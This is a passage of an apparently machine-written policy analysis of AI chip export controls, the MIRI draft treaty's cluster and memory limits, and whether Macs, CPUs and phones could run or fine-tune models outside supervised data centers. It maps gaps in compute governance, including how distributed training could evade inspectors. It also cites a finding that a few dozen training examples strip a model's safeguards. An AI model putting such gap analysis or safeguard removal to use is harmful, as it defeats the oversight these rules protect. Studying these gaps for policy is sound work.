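| AMD EPYC 9355 | about 9 at 32 bits | about 290 | not covered |

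The V100 is a discrete data-center GPU, but it needs no license under these paragraphs. Its TPP is too low for b.1, and its die of about 815 mm² gives it a density of only 2.5. Puri also describes the V100 as free of export controls.

### How Apple classifies its computers

Exporters normally classify their own products. Apple puts every Mac, iPhone and iPad in 5A992.c, the category for mass-market goods with encryption. It also states that none of its products is subject to Regional Stability controls, which BIS applies to chips in 3A090. A computer containing one of those chips would belong in 5A992.z instead.

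The list dates from April 2026, before the M5 Ultra came out, but each line covers all models in a product family, including the Mac Studio. Apple doesn't guarantee that the classifications are correct, and BIS has not necessarily reviewed them, but they are consistent with the calculation above. When a chip is exempt because of its market, the computer containing it also stays out of the .z paragraphs.

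Other restrictions still apply to Apple's products. Nobody may ship a Mac to North Korea without US government permission, for example, or to a company on the government's list of denied parties. These rules depend on who receives the computer, so they apply equally to a Mac mini and a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory.

### The January 2026 rule on China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licenses to send chips in paragraphs a and b to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that have both:

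- a TPP below 21,000
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s

DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers and GPUs. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has faster memory, at 4,800 GB/s. AMD rates the MI325X at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 6,000 GB/s. That gives it a TPP of about 20,900, so it is only just within the limits. Nvidia rates its newer Rubin GPU at about 22,000 GB/s, more than three times the permitted bandwidth.

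Meeting both limits doesn't guarantee a license. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports to China must not delay American orders. Total shipments of the product to China, measured in TPP, may be at most half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment. The buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and military users are excluded. BIS expected the change to add only about 100 applications a year.

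The easier review applies to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. By default, BIS still refuses shipments from other countries to China, and shipments to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere.

The controls had covered memory before, but mostly as a separate product. Paragraph c of 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter. An HBM4 stack would exceed that even if it measured 800 mm², while the DDR5 memory in PCs and servers falls far below it. Paragraph c doesn't apply once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor.

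### Bandwidth and decode speed

The two limits in the January rule correspond to the two quantities in the roofline model, arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. For a single user, bandwidth is the better guide to how quickly a chip can produce an answer, because it limits decode.

This table compares four chips with the H100, which Nvidia rates at 3,350 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The last column gives the upper limit on decoding speed for a dense 27B model at 4.5 bits per weight when the text is short.

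| Chip | TPP, compared with H100 | Bandwidth, compared with H100 | Decode ceiling (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100% | 100% | 223 |
| Nvidia H20 | 15% | 119% | 267 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 42% | 53% | 119 |
| Apple M5 Ultra | 18% | 36% | 80 |
| AMD EPYC 9355 | 2% | 18% | 41 |

Nvidia built the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 threshold in paragraph b, but gave it 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. It could therefore generate text for a single user faster than an H100, although the entry didn't cover it. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required an export license for the H20 and for other chips matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

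The EPYC is an even clearer case, with a fiftieth of the H100's TPP but almost a fifth of its bandwidth. Judged by TPP, it looks useless for a job it can do at a comfortable speed.

TPP remains the better measure for training, for reading long prompts and for serving many users in large batches. On a Mac with an M5 Pro, a program by Rathnayaka and colleagues, with routines written for the Neural Accelerators, read prompts up to 6.4 times as fast as llama.cpp, but memory bandwidth limited its gains in decode. A government worried about data centers has good reason to keep TPP, and it could better judge how well a chip runs models that someone else has trained if it also measured memory bandwidth.

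#### Where a Mac would fall

The January rule's definition of bandwidth includes memory inside and outside the processor's package, so a Mac's unified memory would count. The M5 Ultra's 1,200 GB/s is 18% of the bandwidth limit, and its estimated TPP is 14% of the TPP limit. It would qualify for the easier review, but it needs no license under 3A090 anyway.

To cover the M5 Ultra by bandwidth, a government would have to set a limit of 1,200 GB/s or less, which would also cover the RTX 5090. Covering the M5 Max would require a limit of about 614 GB/s. The EPYC 9355 has the same bandwidth with all twelve of its memory channels in use, so a limit at that level would also cover ordinary servers that run databases and websites. Puri raises a similar problem with lower arithmetic thresholds.

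Bandwidth also doesn't measure memory capacity, and a Mac with 512 GB has sixteen times as much memory as an RTX 5090. (The draft treaty in the next section does count capacity.) A limit per chip doesn't account for linking chips together. Four M5 Ultras have a combined bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, as much as an H200, though they used only a fraction of it when running Muse Spark Open.

### Renting chips instead of importing them

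A company that can't import H100s may be able to rent them in another country. This used to be legal, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, which traces the position to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

The November 2026 rule narrows this opening by requiring exporters to get a license if they know that covered chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Data centers that already provided this much computing have 90 days to get a license. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

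An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the limit of 12 million is equivalent to about 758 H100s. A Chinese company can still rent several hundred H100s without triggering this provision. That is plenty for running even the largest open-weight models, though not for training a leading one. The provision covers only chips in 3A090 and products that contain them, so a data center of about 4,200 Mac Studios with M5 Ultras, which would have the same total TPP, would not count toward the limit.

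## A draft treaty that registers clusters of AI chips

US export rules mostly apply to chips individually. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses the same measure of speed, TPP, but totals it across each cluster of chips.

Four MIRI researchers published the draft in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades. They fear that such an AI would cause human extinction and argue that even a 10% chance of this is unacceptable. They concede that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet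 and describe many of the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

### Limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | no approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | ban |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | ban |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their draft treaty limits the number of operations used in training instead. The top limit is below the totals for DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ operations) and gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10²⁴), so no developer could legally train another model on that scale.

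Fine-tuning at home would remain legal. The usual estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens, so fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on 100 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about a six-hundredth of the lowest threshold.

### Sixteen H100s

Governments have to know where the chips are to enforce limits on training, so the draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as one with more computing power than 16 H100s (a combined TPP of 253,440). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would count.

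Countries would have 120 days to bring every covered cluster into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. A large data center could stay where it was, under the same owner. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move the chips to a larger center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, because companies already rent computing power this way. But moving the chips would defeat the purpose of running models at home to keep data private.

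The number 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the draft assumes that training achieves half of that:

16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At this rate, the largest unregistered cluster would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

### Which processors are AI chips?

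The draft defines AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations". Its examples are GPUs, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), neural processors and other accelerators. The term may also include hardware designed for something else that people can effectively repurpose for AI. An annex, not yet written, would make the definition more precise.

CPUs are not on the list, and nobody designs an ordinary CPU primarily for AI. The repurposing clause could still cover some, most likely Intel's server chips with AMX, matrix units that Intel added largely for AI.

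It is harder to tell whether the definition covers integrated GPUs. The list includes "GPUs" without qualification, which, read literally, covers integrated ones. But a laptop's GPU exists mainly to draw the screen, so it fails the "designed primarily" test. Gaming cards also fail that test, although the repurposing clause fits them well.

A phone's neural processor meets the definition best, since it does little except AI, but it is only one part of a chip that isn't primarily for AI. Scher and colleagues evidently don't mean to include phones, since they write that inspectors could easily tell AI chips from smartphone chips by the AI chips' large high-bandwidth memory and specialized matrix units, among other features. Matrix units are now a weak test, because phones and Macs have them too.

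These doubts hardly matter for the cluster limit, because a few consumer chips are too slow to reach it. The table uses the TPP figures from the previous section. The phone figure comes from Hao and colleagues' measurement on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3.

| Processor | AI chip under the draft? | Number needed to exceed 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | yes | 17 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | probably | 38 |
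| Intel Xeon 6980P | unclear | about 60 |
| Apple M5 Ultra | unclear | about 90 |
| AMD EPYC 9355 | probably not | about 870 |
| Phone neural processor | yes by itself, probably not as part of a phone chip | about 1,300 |

The definition of an AI chip matters much more for sales. Under the draft, an international technical body would authorize and track every sale of AI chips, and would monitor new ones until they were installed in a declared facility. Read literally, this would rule out selling AI chips to households. Scher and colleagues probably don't intend that, because elsewhere they allow small unregistered sets of chips and mention monitoring only sales of more than one H100-equivalent. The RTX 5090 (0.42 H100-equivalents) and the M5 Ultra (0.18) are both below that threshold. The draft also bans research into faster or more efficient AI chips, so if the M5 Ultra counted as one, Apple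 might not be allowed to design a better successor.

A later MIRI paper, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), is stricter than the draft treaty about sales. It suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer these buyers toward cloud services, because chips spread among many owners would be hard to gather later. If gaming cards counted as AI chips, this would affect people who run models at home far more than the treaty's 16-chip limit would.

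### The memory amendment

In April 2026, MIRI added a second limit. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a developer could split a large training run among many small sites connected over the internet, each with less computing power than 16 H100s. The original draft already prohibited this, but an inspector who found one site might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run.

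Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the computing limit and still hold a large model. The amended definition therefore also covers any cluster with more accelerator memory than 16 H100s, which have 80 GB each:

16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB

With less memory at each site, a developer would have to use a smaller model or divide it among more sites. MIRI calculates that secret training would need five times as many sites and cost nearly twice as much. More sites would also need more staff, who might report the project.

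In June 2026, the version of the treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, still had only the computing limit.

### Linked Macs

Linking several of the largest Mac Studios gives these totals:

| Macs with 512 GB | Memory | Share of memory limit | H100-equivalents | Share of computing limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 GB | 80% | 0.36 | 2% |
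| 3 | 1,536 GB | 120% | 0.54 | 3% |
| 4 | 2,048 GB | 160% | 0.72 | 5% |

Three or four Macs would exceed the memory limit if their memory counted, even though together they have less computing power than a single H100. They would also qualify as a cluster, since they are in one place and work together.

Whether the Macs' memory counts toward the limit depends on the wording. The MIRI post first describes the limit as 1,280 GB of "high-bandwidth memory", but its definition says "accelerator memory". Macs have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so four of them would count as 0 GB under the first wording. They use LPDDR, a low-power type also found in phones. "Accelerator memory" could mean any memory that an accelerator uses, and a Mac's GPU can use nearly all of the machine's 512 GB.

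The full paper behind the amendment favors the narrower reading. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, writes the limit as "1,280 GB HBM" and states that rendering farms, which use the GDDR memory found on gaming cards, fall well below it. GDDR is on the same card as the GPU and serves nothing else, so it is accelerator memory in any ordinary sense. If even GDDR doesn't count, a Mac's shared memory shouldn't either. (Rahman also writes at one point that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would need to register, but this is probably a slip.)

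The broader reading could also require ordinary offices to register, which the drafters surely don't want. Chips form a cluster merely by being in the same place, so an office with 81 laptops that have 16 GB of unified memory each would have 1,296 GB and need to register, if the laptops' chips counted as AI chips. Writing "high-bandwidth memory" in the definition would prevent this but exempt Mac clusters. Counting shared memory only when the machines work on the same task would also prevent it, and would still cover Mac clusters.

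Covering them would do little to serve the treaty's purpose. If four M5 Ultras trained a model at half the estimated peak speed of their GPUs, they would take more than a year to reach 10²² operations and over a century to reach 10²⁴. They could contribute to a larger network of sites, but chips with much more computing power relative to their memory would suit that better.

Even under the broad reading, unregistered hardware could run very large models. At 4.5 bits per weight, 1,280 GB holds about 2.3 trillion parameters, before counting the KV cache. Two Macs with 512 GB each, or four with 256 GB each, could run Amazon's Ergo or Meta's Muse Spark Open without registration, but Kimi K3 would be too large.

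### Running models that already exist

The draft mostly doesn't aim to restrict local inference. Developers have already released the weights of many models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues write that it isn't feasible to prevent people from using them. They also want to preserve the economic value of existing AI. Data centers could keep running today's models under monitoring, and a person with one Mac, gaming PC or phone could run them without monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers likewise counts running trained models among the harmless uses that such rules would allow.

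The draft would affect people who run models locally mainly by stopping the supply of better models. Someone who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep it, but Moonshot couldn't train a larger successor. The draft's restrictions on research would also slow improvement in smaller models, because they cover new training and inference methods that would make general-purpose AI more capable.

Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats local users in much the same way. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026), Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but would not try to find existing copies. Nobody would need a license for a phone or laptop. If the world produced about twice as much consumer hardware as it does now, governments might limit production through tradable permits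 or require chips that can't train AI.

The exemption for inference depends on how capable existing models are. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, AI systems didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by being run. They add that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, or could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. That would be more invasive. (The next section takes up whether anyone could verify such limits.)

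Open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025, notably at cyberattacks. A government that signed the treaty now would have less reason to assume that existing models are safe to leave alone, though the improvement doesn't show that they could cause a catastrophe.

### Why 16, and not fewer?

Scher and colleagues give reasons for exempting small owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many, so nobody would exceed the threshold by accident with a few old game consoles. They also think that training on this scale probably poses little risk. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. Data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

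The treaty's drafters accept that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, which the book describes as clearly safe. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, from If Anyone Builds It, concedes to people who object to any limit on private ownership that something would be lost. It argues that a limit set too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects, while one set too high could kill everyone. This argument depends on the claim that superintelligence would be fatal, which many experts consider possible but far from certain.

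The book's online material compared the H100 with consumer CPUs and described data-center chips as tens to thousands of times faster. Some readers objected that the fair comparison is with consumer GPUs, which do most of the AI work in a home computer and are much closer to an H100 in speed.

One of the passage's writers agreed that consumer GPUs might be the better comparison, and guessed that the best ones are within a factor of ten of an H100. But the writer defended using ordinary computers to judge how much the treaty would burden the public, arguing that banning the best gaming cards would be tolerable while banning laptops would be very burdensome or impossible. The writer tentatively expected the treaty to control the desktop GPUs that Nvidia sells for AI, and wanted the technical body to set the exact threshold.

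The critics are right about the hardware, since an H100 is only 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090 by TPP. The $500,000 figure therefore overstates the cost of reaching the limit. At Nvidia's list price, 38 RTX 5090s cost about $76,000, not counting the computers to put them in. A small company could afford that many cards, though one person needs far fewer to run a model.

Others have argued that the limit is too strict. The largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years at 16-bit precision. One critic suggested allowing 64 chips instead. One of the drafters replied that the treaty is meant to stop training at 10²⁴ operations, a far lower level.

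Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the cluster limit would have to shrink just as fast to give the same protection. It would equal the computing power of four M5 Ultras after a little under three years, and that of one after about four years. Scher and colleagues give this as a main reason for restricting research, since ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous.

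## What a rule on discrete GPUs alone would stop

Suppose a government required a license to own a discrete GPU, or let owners run only approved models on one, and left all other processors alone. Licensed data centers could still serve the public under supervision. The rule as stated would miss data-center chips that aren't GPUs, such as Google's TPUs, so assume it covers those too. Assume also that people register or hand in the gaming cards they already own, which is generous because manufacturers have sold hundreds of millions of them. Anyone without a license would still have CPUs, Macs and phones.

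Whether those are enough depends mostly on how many tokens a user needs in a day.

### Three users

The workloads below are invented, but their sizes are realistic.

| User | Tokens written per day | New tokens read per day |
|---|---|---|
| One person asking an assistant 50 questions | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| A small team with ten coding agents, for eight hours | 5 million | 37 million |
| An organization with 2,000 agents, around the clock | 3 billion | 22 billion |

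Each agent writes 500,000 tokens in eight hours, an average of 17 a second, and reads about 7.5 new tokens for each one it writes. This ratio comes from a load test by Vultr, a cloud company, and real agents vary widely.

The person with an assistant would hardly notice the rule. An M4 Pro running Qwen3-30B-A3B would take about 18 seconds to handle a question with 4,000 tokens of context and a 1,000-token answer, based on the speeds measured with MLX. All fifty questions would take 15 minutes. A desktop CPU would probably need more than a minute per question, which is slow but workable.

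The team would want a stronger model, such as Muse Spark Open on four M5 Ultra Mac Studios. KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026) reports 36.73 tokens a second in Apple's test. At 36 tokens a second, one stream would produce about 3.1 million tokens a day. The team needs 5 million, so its agents would have to share the cluster through batching.

Batching helps a Mac less than it helps a data-center GPU. When Barrios (2026), in *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon*, ran 16 requests at once on an M4 Max, total output rose 3.7 times with a 0.6-billion-parameter model but only 2.6 times with an 8-billion-parameter one. Mixture-of-experts models tend to gain less, as they do on server CPUs. A cluster of Macs must also send more data over its cables as the batch grows, and Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Private LLMs*, measured only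 a quarter of the rated speed on each Thunderbolt 5 link. But simultaneous requests can share some of the fixed delays that slow the cluster. The estimates here assume a threefold gain, to 108 tokens a second, which is probably generous.

The cluster must also read. MindStudio, a software company, reports that four Mac Studios read prompts at about 238 tokens a second with the much larger Kimi K3. Those were probably M3 Ultras, and the M5 Ultra reads up to 4.6 times as fast, so 1,000 tokens a second is a reasonable guess for Muse Spark Open. The team's daily work would then take one cluster:

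5 million ÷ 108 + 37 million ÷ 1,000 ≈ 83,000 seconds, or 23 hours

One cluster of four Macs could just keep up by running day and night. To finish in an eight-hour working day, the team would need three clusters, or twelve Macs. *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* (Dent, 2026) gives a price of $11,299 per machine, so four Macs cost about $45,000 and twelve cost about $136,000. That is a serious expense for a small company, but plenty of small companies spend as much on equipment.

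The organization needs 600 times as much as the team. It would have to run about 580 clusters continuously, or 2,300 Macs, which would cost $26 million and draw up to 700 kilowatts. With server CPUs, it would need a similar number of machines, around 2,000. At the speeds estimated earlier for very large models without any GPU, each server could process the necessary input and generate about 1.5 million tokens a day.

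### The same model on GPUs

Those costs need to be compared with the price of doing the same work on GPUs. Kimi K3 has run on both Macs and GPUs, so a fairly direct comparison is possible. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports 1,622 tokens a second per GPU for coding agents on AMD's MI355X, a data-center chip, with each user getting 50 tokens a second. MindStudio's four Macs generated 14.7 tokens a second.

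It is unclear whether the 1,622 includes tokens read as well as tokens written. The table treats it as including both, which favors the Macs, and applies the same 7.5-to-1 ratio to them.

| Kimi K3 | One MI355X, as part of a server | Four Macs, one request | Four Macs, batched (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, read and written | 1,622 | 85 | 157 |
| Price | about $75,000 | $64,000 | $64,000 |
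| Tokens per second for each $1,000 | 22 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Power | about 2,000 watts | about 1,080 watts | about 1,080 watts |
| Tokens per joule | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The GPU price in the table is a guess, at double the price per H100 to allow for a newer chip. Huang and colleagues put a server with eight H100s at around $300,000, or $37,500 per GPU. AMD rates the MI355X at 1,400 watts, and the rest of the power figure in the table is the GPU's share of the server and cooling. For the Macs' power, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026) cites Apple's maximum of 270 watts for an M3 Ultra machine.

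On these figures, the GPU processes about nine times as many tokens per dollar as the batched Macs and five or six times as many per joule. If the 1,622 figure includes only written tokens, the GPU's lead is more than eight times as large.

The Macs compare better with GPUs in another pair of tests. With 200 simultaneous requests, Vultr's server with eight MI325X GPUs generated 444 tokens a second using Kimi K2.5. Four M3 Ultras generated 28.3 a second with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of the same size, in the test that AppleInsider reported. At Huang and colleagues' prices, the server generates only about twice as many tokens per dollar as the Macs, though it was also processing 3,300 input tokens a second. Vultr's setup was probably far from the best possible. Each of its GPUs processed less than a third as many tokens as an MI355X does with a much larger model, a larger gap than the difference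 between two chip generations would normally explain.

Renting is even cheaper for anyone who can't keep a server busy. SemiAnalysis calculates that Kimi K3 costs $0.26 per million tokens at the rates of large cloud companies. At that rate, the team's 42 million tokens would cost about $11 a day, compared with $41 a day for one Mac cluster if its price is spread over three years. The organization would pay about $2.4 million a year for GPUs, or nearly $9 million for Macs, before electricity, space and staff. A cloud company would add its own margin to the $0.26, but Kimi K3 is a larger model than the one on the Macs.

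An organization without a license could therefore continue, at several times the cost. Most would presumably move to a licensed data center, where the government could supervise them. An attempted attack that uses 100 million tokens, AISI's limit in its network test, would occupy a four-Mac cluster for a little over two days. A thousand attempts in a month would take about 300 Macs.

### Energy for a single user

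Some comparisons show Macs using far less energy than GPUs, but mostly for one user at a time. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) reports that an M3 Ultra produced up to 23 times as many tokens per joule as an RTX 5090, while the RTX 5090 was up to three times as fast. Those two maximums can hardly come from the same test, because at full power, a card running three times as fast as a 270-watt Mac would use less energy per token, even at the 575-watt limit that *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists for the RTX 5090. The largest differences in energy use probably involve models that don't fit in the card's memory.

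*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates that 174 Mac Studios drawing a total of 24 kilowatts could replace 12 servers with two H100s each, which together draw 110 kilowatts. This estimate is hard to accept because it implies about 9 kilowatts per server, although two H100s draw at most 1.4 kilowatts. Two H100s also don't have enough memory for the 671-billion-parameter model in the example. The paper's point about idle time is better, since its scenario assumes that companies use their own AI hardware only 15–40% of the time, and an idle M3 Ultra Mac Studio draws 9 watts.

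A team with irregular work may well use less electricity running Macs than running its own GPU server. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) concludes that the Mac's advantage largely disappears for an organization that can keep large batches running.

### Fine-tuning

The rule would not stop people from adapting models either. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-9B on examples of 2,048 tokens. Four M3 Ultra Macs processed 1,210 tokens a second, compared with 1,045 for one H100 and 3,830 for four H100s. If eight H100s were twice as fast as four, a complete eight-H100 server costing $300,000 would process slightly fewer tokens a second per dollar than the four Macs, which cost $10,000 each.

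However, the test favors the Macs. The H100 trained a 9-billion-parameter model at 1,045 tokens a second, which takes about 56 trillion operations a second, close to its limit for 32-bit numbers. It could be several times faster with the 16-bit numbers that most developers use. Macs have a clearer advantage in memory. Training on examples of 16,384 tokens needs at least 215 GiB in this setup, which fits in one large Mac but not in an 80 GB H100.

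Some fine-tuning needs very little hardware of any kind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, is more demanding, but most of the work is inference. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that generating the practice attempts often takes over 90% of the time. The company generated the attempts on Macs and updated the weights on a data-center GPU. Under the rule, such a project would still need access to a licensed GPU.

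### Is consumer hardware slow enough to ignore?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart, both then at MIRI, consider what governments could do if they had to control inference as well as training. If consumer hardware can run the model, Scher and Thiergart think it is likely infeasible to bring all that hardware under a governing authority. But they say limits on data-center chips could still work if consumer machines run the model much more slowly.

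The figures above suggest that this condition holds for organizations but not for individuals. With Kimi K3, one GPU matches the total output of 10 to 19 four-Mac clusters. The gap is much smaller for a single user, who gets 50 tokens a second on the GPUs and 14.7 on the Macs. A wait three times as long will not deter someone with a strong reason to run a model privately.

Scher and Thiergart also worry that people could pool large amounts of consumer hardware, though they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice. They seem right about 2,300 Macs in one organization, but nobody would notice twelve in a small office.

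Other recent work mostly leaves the question open. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international agreements, covers only specialized AI chips. It leaves to further research whether consumer GPUs and CPUs could be used to break an agreement.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds that fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology. The ratings rest on evidence from four large vendors. Ansari does not rate local use separately and treats it as a gap in coverage.

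How much that gap matters depends on whether harm grows with the number of tokens. The organization in the example generates as many tokens as 60,000 people using assistants, so supervision of data centers could cover most heavy use and still miss a large number of users. Such supervision would be valuable against mass surveillance or thousands of simultaneous cyberattacks, but it would do much less about Puri's disinformation campaign, whose 10 million tokens would take the four-Mac cluster about a day. Ansari also finds no method adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, so the gap is not limited to small users.

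Gomes argues instead that restrictions on models push people toward unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips unless governments offer a supervised alternative. Gomes would keep weights open and build checks into the hardware to prove that each chip complies with the rules.

A rule on discrete GPUs would cause some of the displacement Gomes describes. The person and the team would move to Macs and CPUs, where no one supervises them, but the organization would have a financial reason to stay in a licensed data center. This fits Gomes' expectation that more activity stays visible when there are supervised alternatives.

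Gomes' own evidence also shows a problem with the hardware solution. Much of it concerns US export controls on chips, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs. In those cases, restricting hardware displaced activity. If checks were built only into data-center GPUs, people could still run models on Macs and CPUs, just as they could under the hypothetical rule.

### Extending the rule to other processors

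A government could close that loophole by extending the rule to every processor that runs language models at a useful speed. The table gives rough sales figures for recent years, based on market estimates.

| Hardware | New units a year | Main chip designers | Ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete GPUs for PCs | tens of millions | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | games, 3D design, video, science |
| Macs | 20–25 million | Apple | office work, video, music, programming |
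| All PCs, including Macs | 250–300 million | Intel, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm | nearly all office and school work |
| Smartphones | about 1.2 billion | Qualcomm, MediaTek, Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Google | communication, payments, photos, navigation |

About a dozen companies design most of these processors, and even fewer factories can make the advanced ones. If governments agreed on a technical restriction for new chips, they would know which companies to contact, so the number of designers is not the main obstacle.

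Developing the restriction would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that secure controls on AI chips would need 18 months to 4 years of development and about 4 more years to spread widely, or roughly 5.5 to 8 years in total. That estimate is for chips that data centers replace sooner than families replace laptops. Cost is less of a problem, since one proposed design would take up under 1% of an H100's area.

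Deciding what the chip should forbid is harder. A counter can record how many operations a phone performs, but the phone uses the same circuits to sharpen photos, transcribe speech and translate signs. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training in data centers with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but this has not been tested against people who disguise what they are doing. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of the phones and PCs sold in a year, about 15 million owners would be falsely accused.

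A more accurate test would have to look at the software or the text. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run. On a personal device, the government would be inspecting the private conversations and documents that people give their assistants.

A government could instead exempt households and count the total computing power that one organization controls, whatever kind of chip provides it. With the MIRI treaty's limit of 16 H100s, this rule would cover the large user, whose 2,300 M5 Ultras equal about 420 H100s by TPP, but not the team, whose twelve Macs equal about two. However, roughly 440 ordinary servers with two EPYC 9355 processors each would also exceed the limit, even if a company used them for databases and websites.

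### Limits on memory or on releasing weights

For very large models, a rule based on memory would be more precise than one based on processor type. Few households need a computer with 512 GB of memory that a GPU can use, so requiring a license for such machines would mainly inconvenience video studios, designers and researchers. The rule would have to count linked computers together, since four Macs with 256 GB each can hold Muse Spark Open. It would also have to exempt or register servers, which routinely have a terabyte of memory or more.

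A memory limit would slow people down more than it would stop them. Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, ran a DeepSeek model of about 750 billion parameters on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory by loading most of the weights from the laptop's storage as needed. It generated 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second. Willison (2026) relays a similar experiment in which an iPhone ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model at 0.6 tokens a second. These speeds are too slow for conversation. But with short prompts, the MacBook at its best speed could write about 62,000 tokens a day, slightly more than the person with the assistant needs.

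Smaller models also keep improving, so a memory limit would hold most private users back for only some months, perhaps a year. Regulators would then have to lower the limit to keep the same effect.

Limits on releasing weights apply before a model reaches anyone's computer. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a dangerous model's weights in the data center that trained it, or in a few others, with security strong enough to resist even the country that operates them. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop and warn that it may be the only chance to monitor inference. A government would have to supervise perhaps a few dozen developers instead of more than a billion new devices a year. Limiting release is the only option that would keep a future model from a person with one laptop without inspecting the laptop.

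A ban on releases would also do the most harm to people who use open models for good reasons. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centers, 30 of them with GPUs. Elsewhere, an open-weight model on an ordinary server may be the only way for a hospital or ministry to use AI without sending its data abroad. A ban would deny them future open models, while a rule on discrete GPUs would mostly leave them able to run such models on ordinary servers.

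A ban would also need international agreement, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and an American ban would mainly shift users toward them. No ban could recall models people have already downloaded, including Kimi K3.1 Pro.
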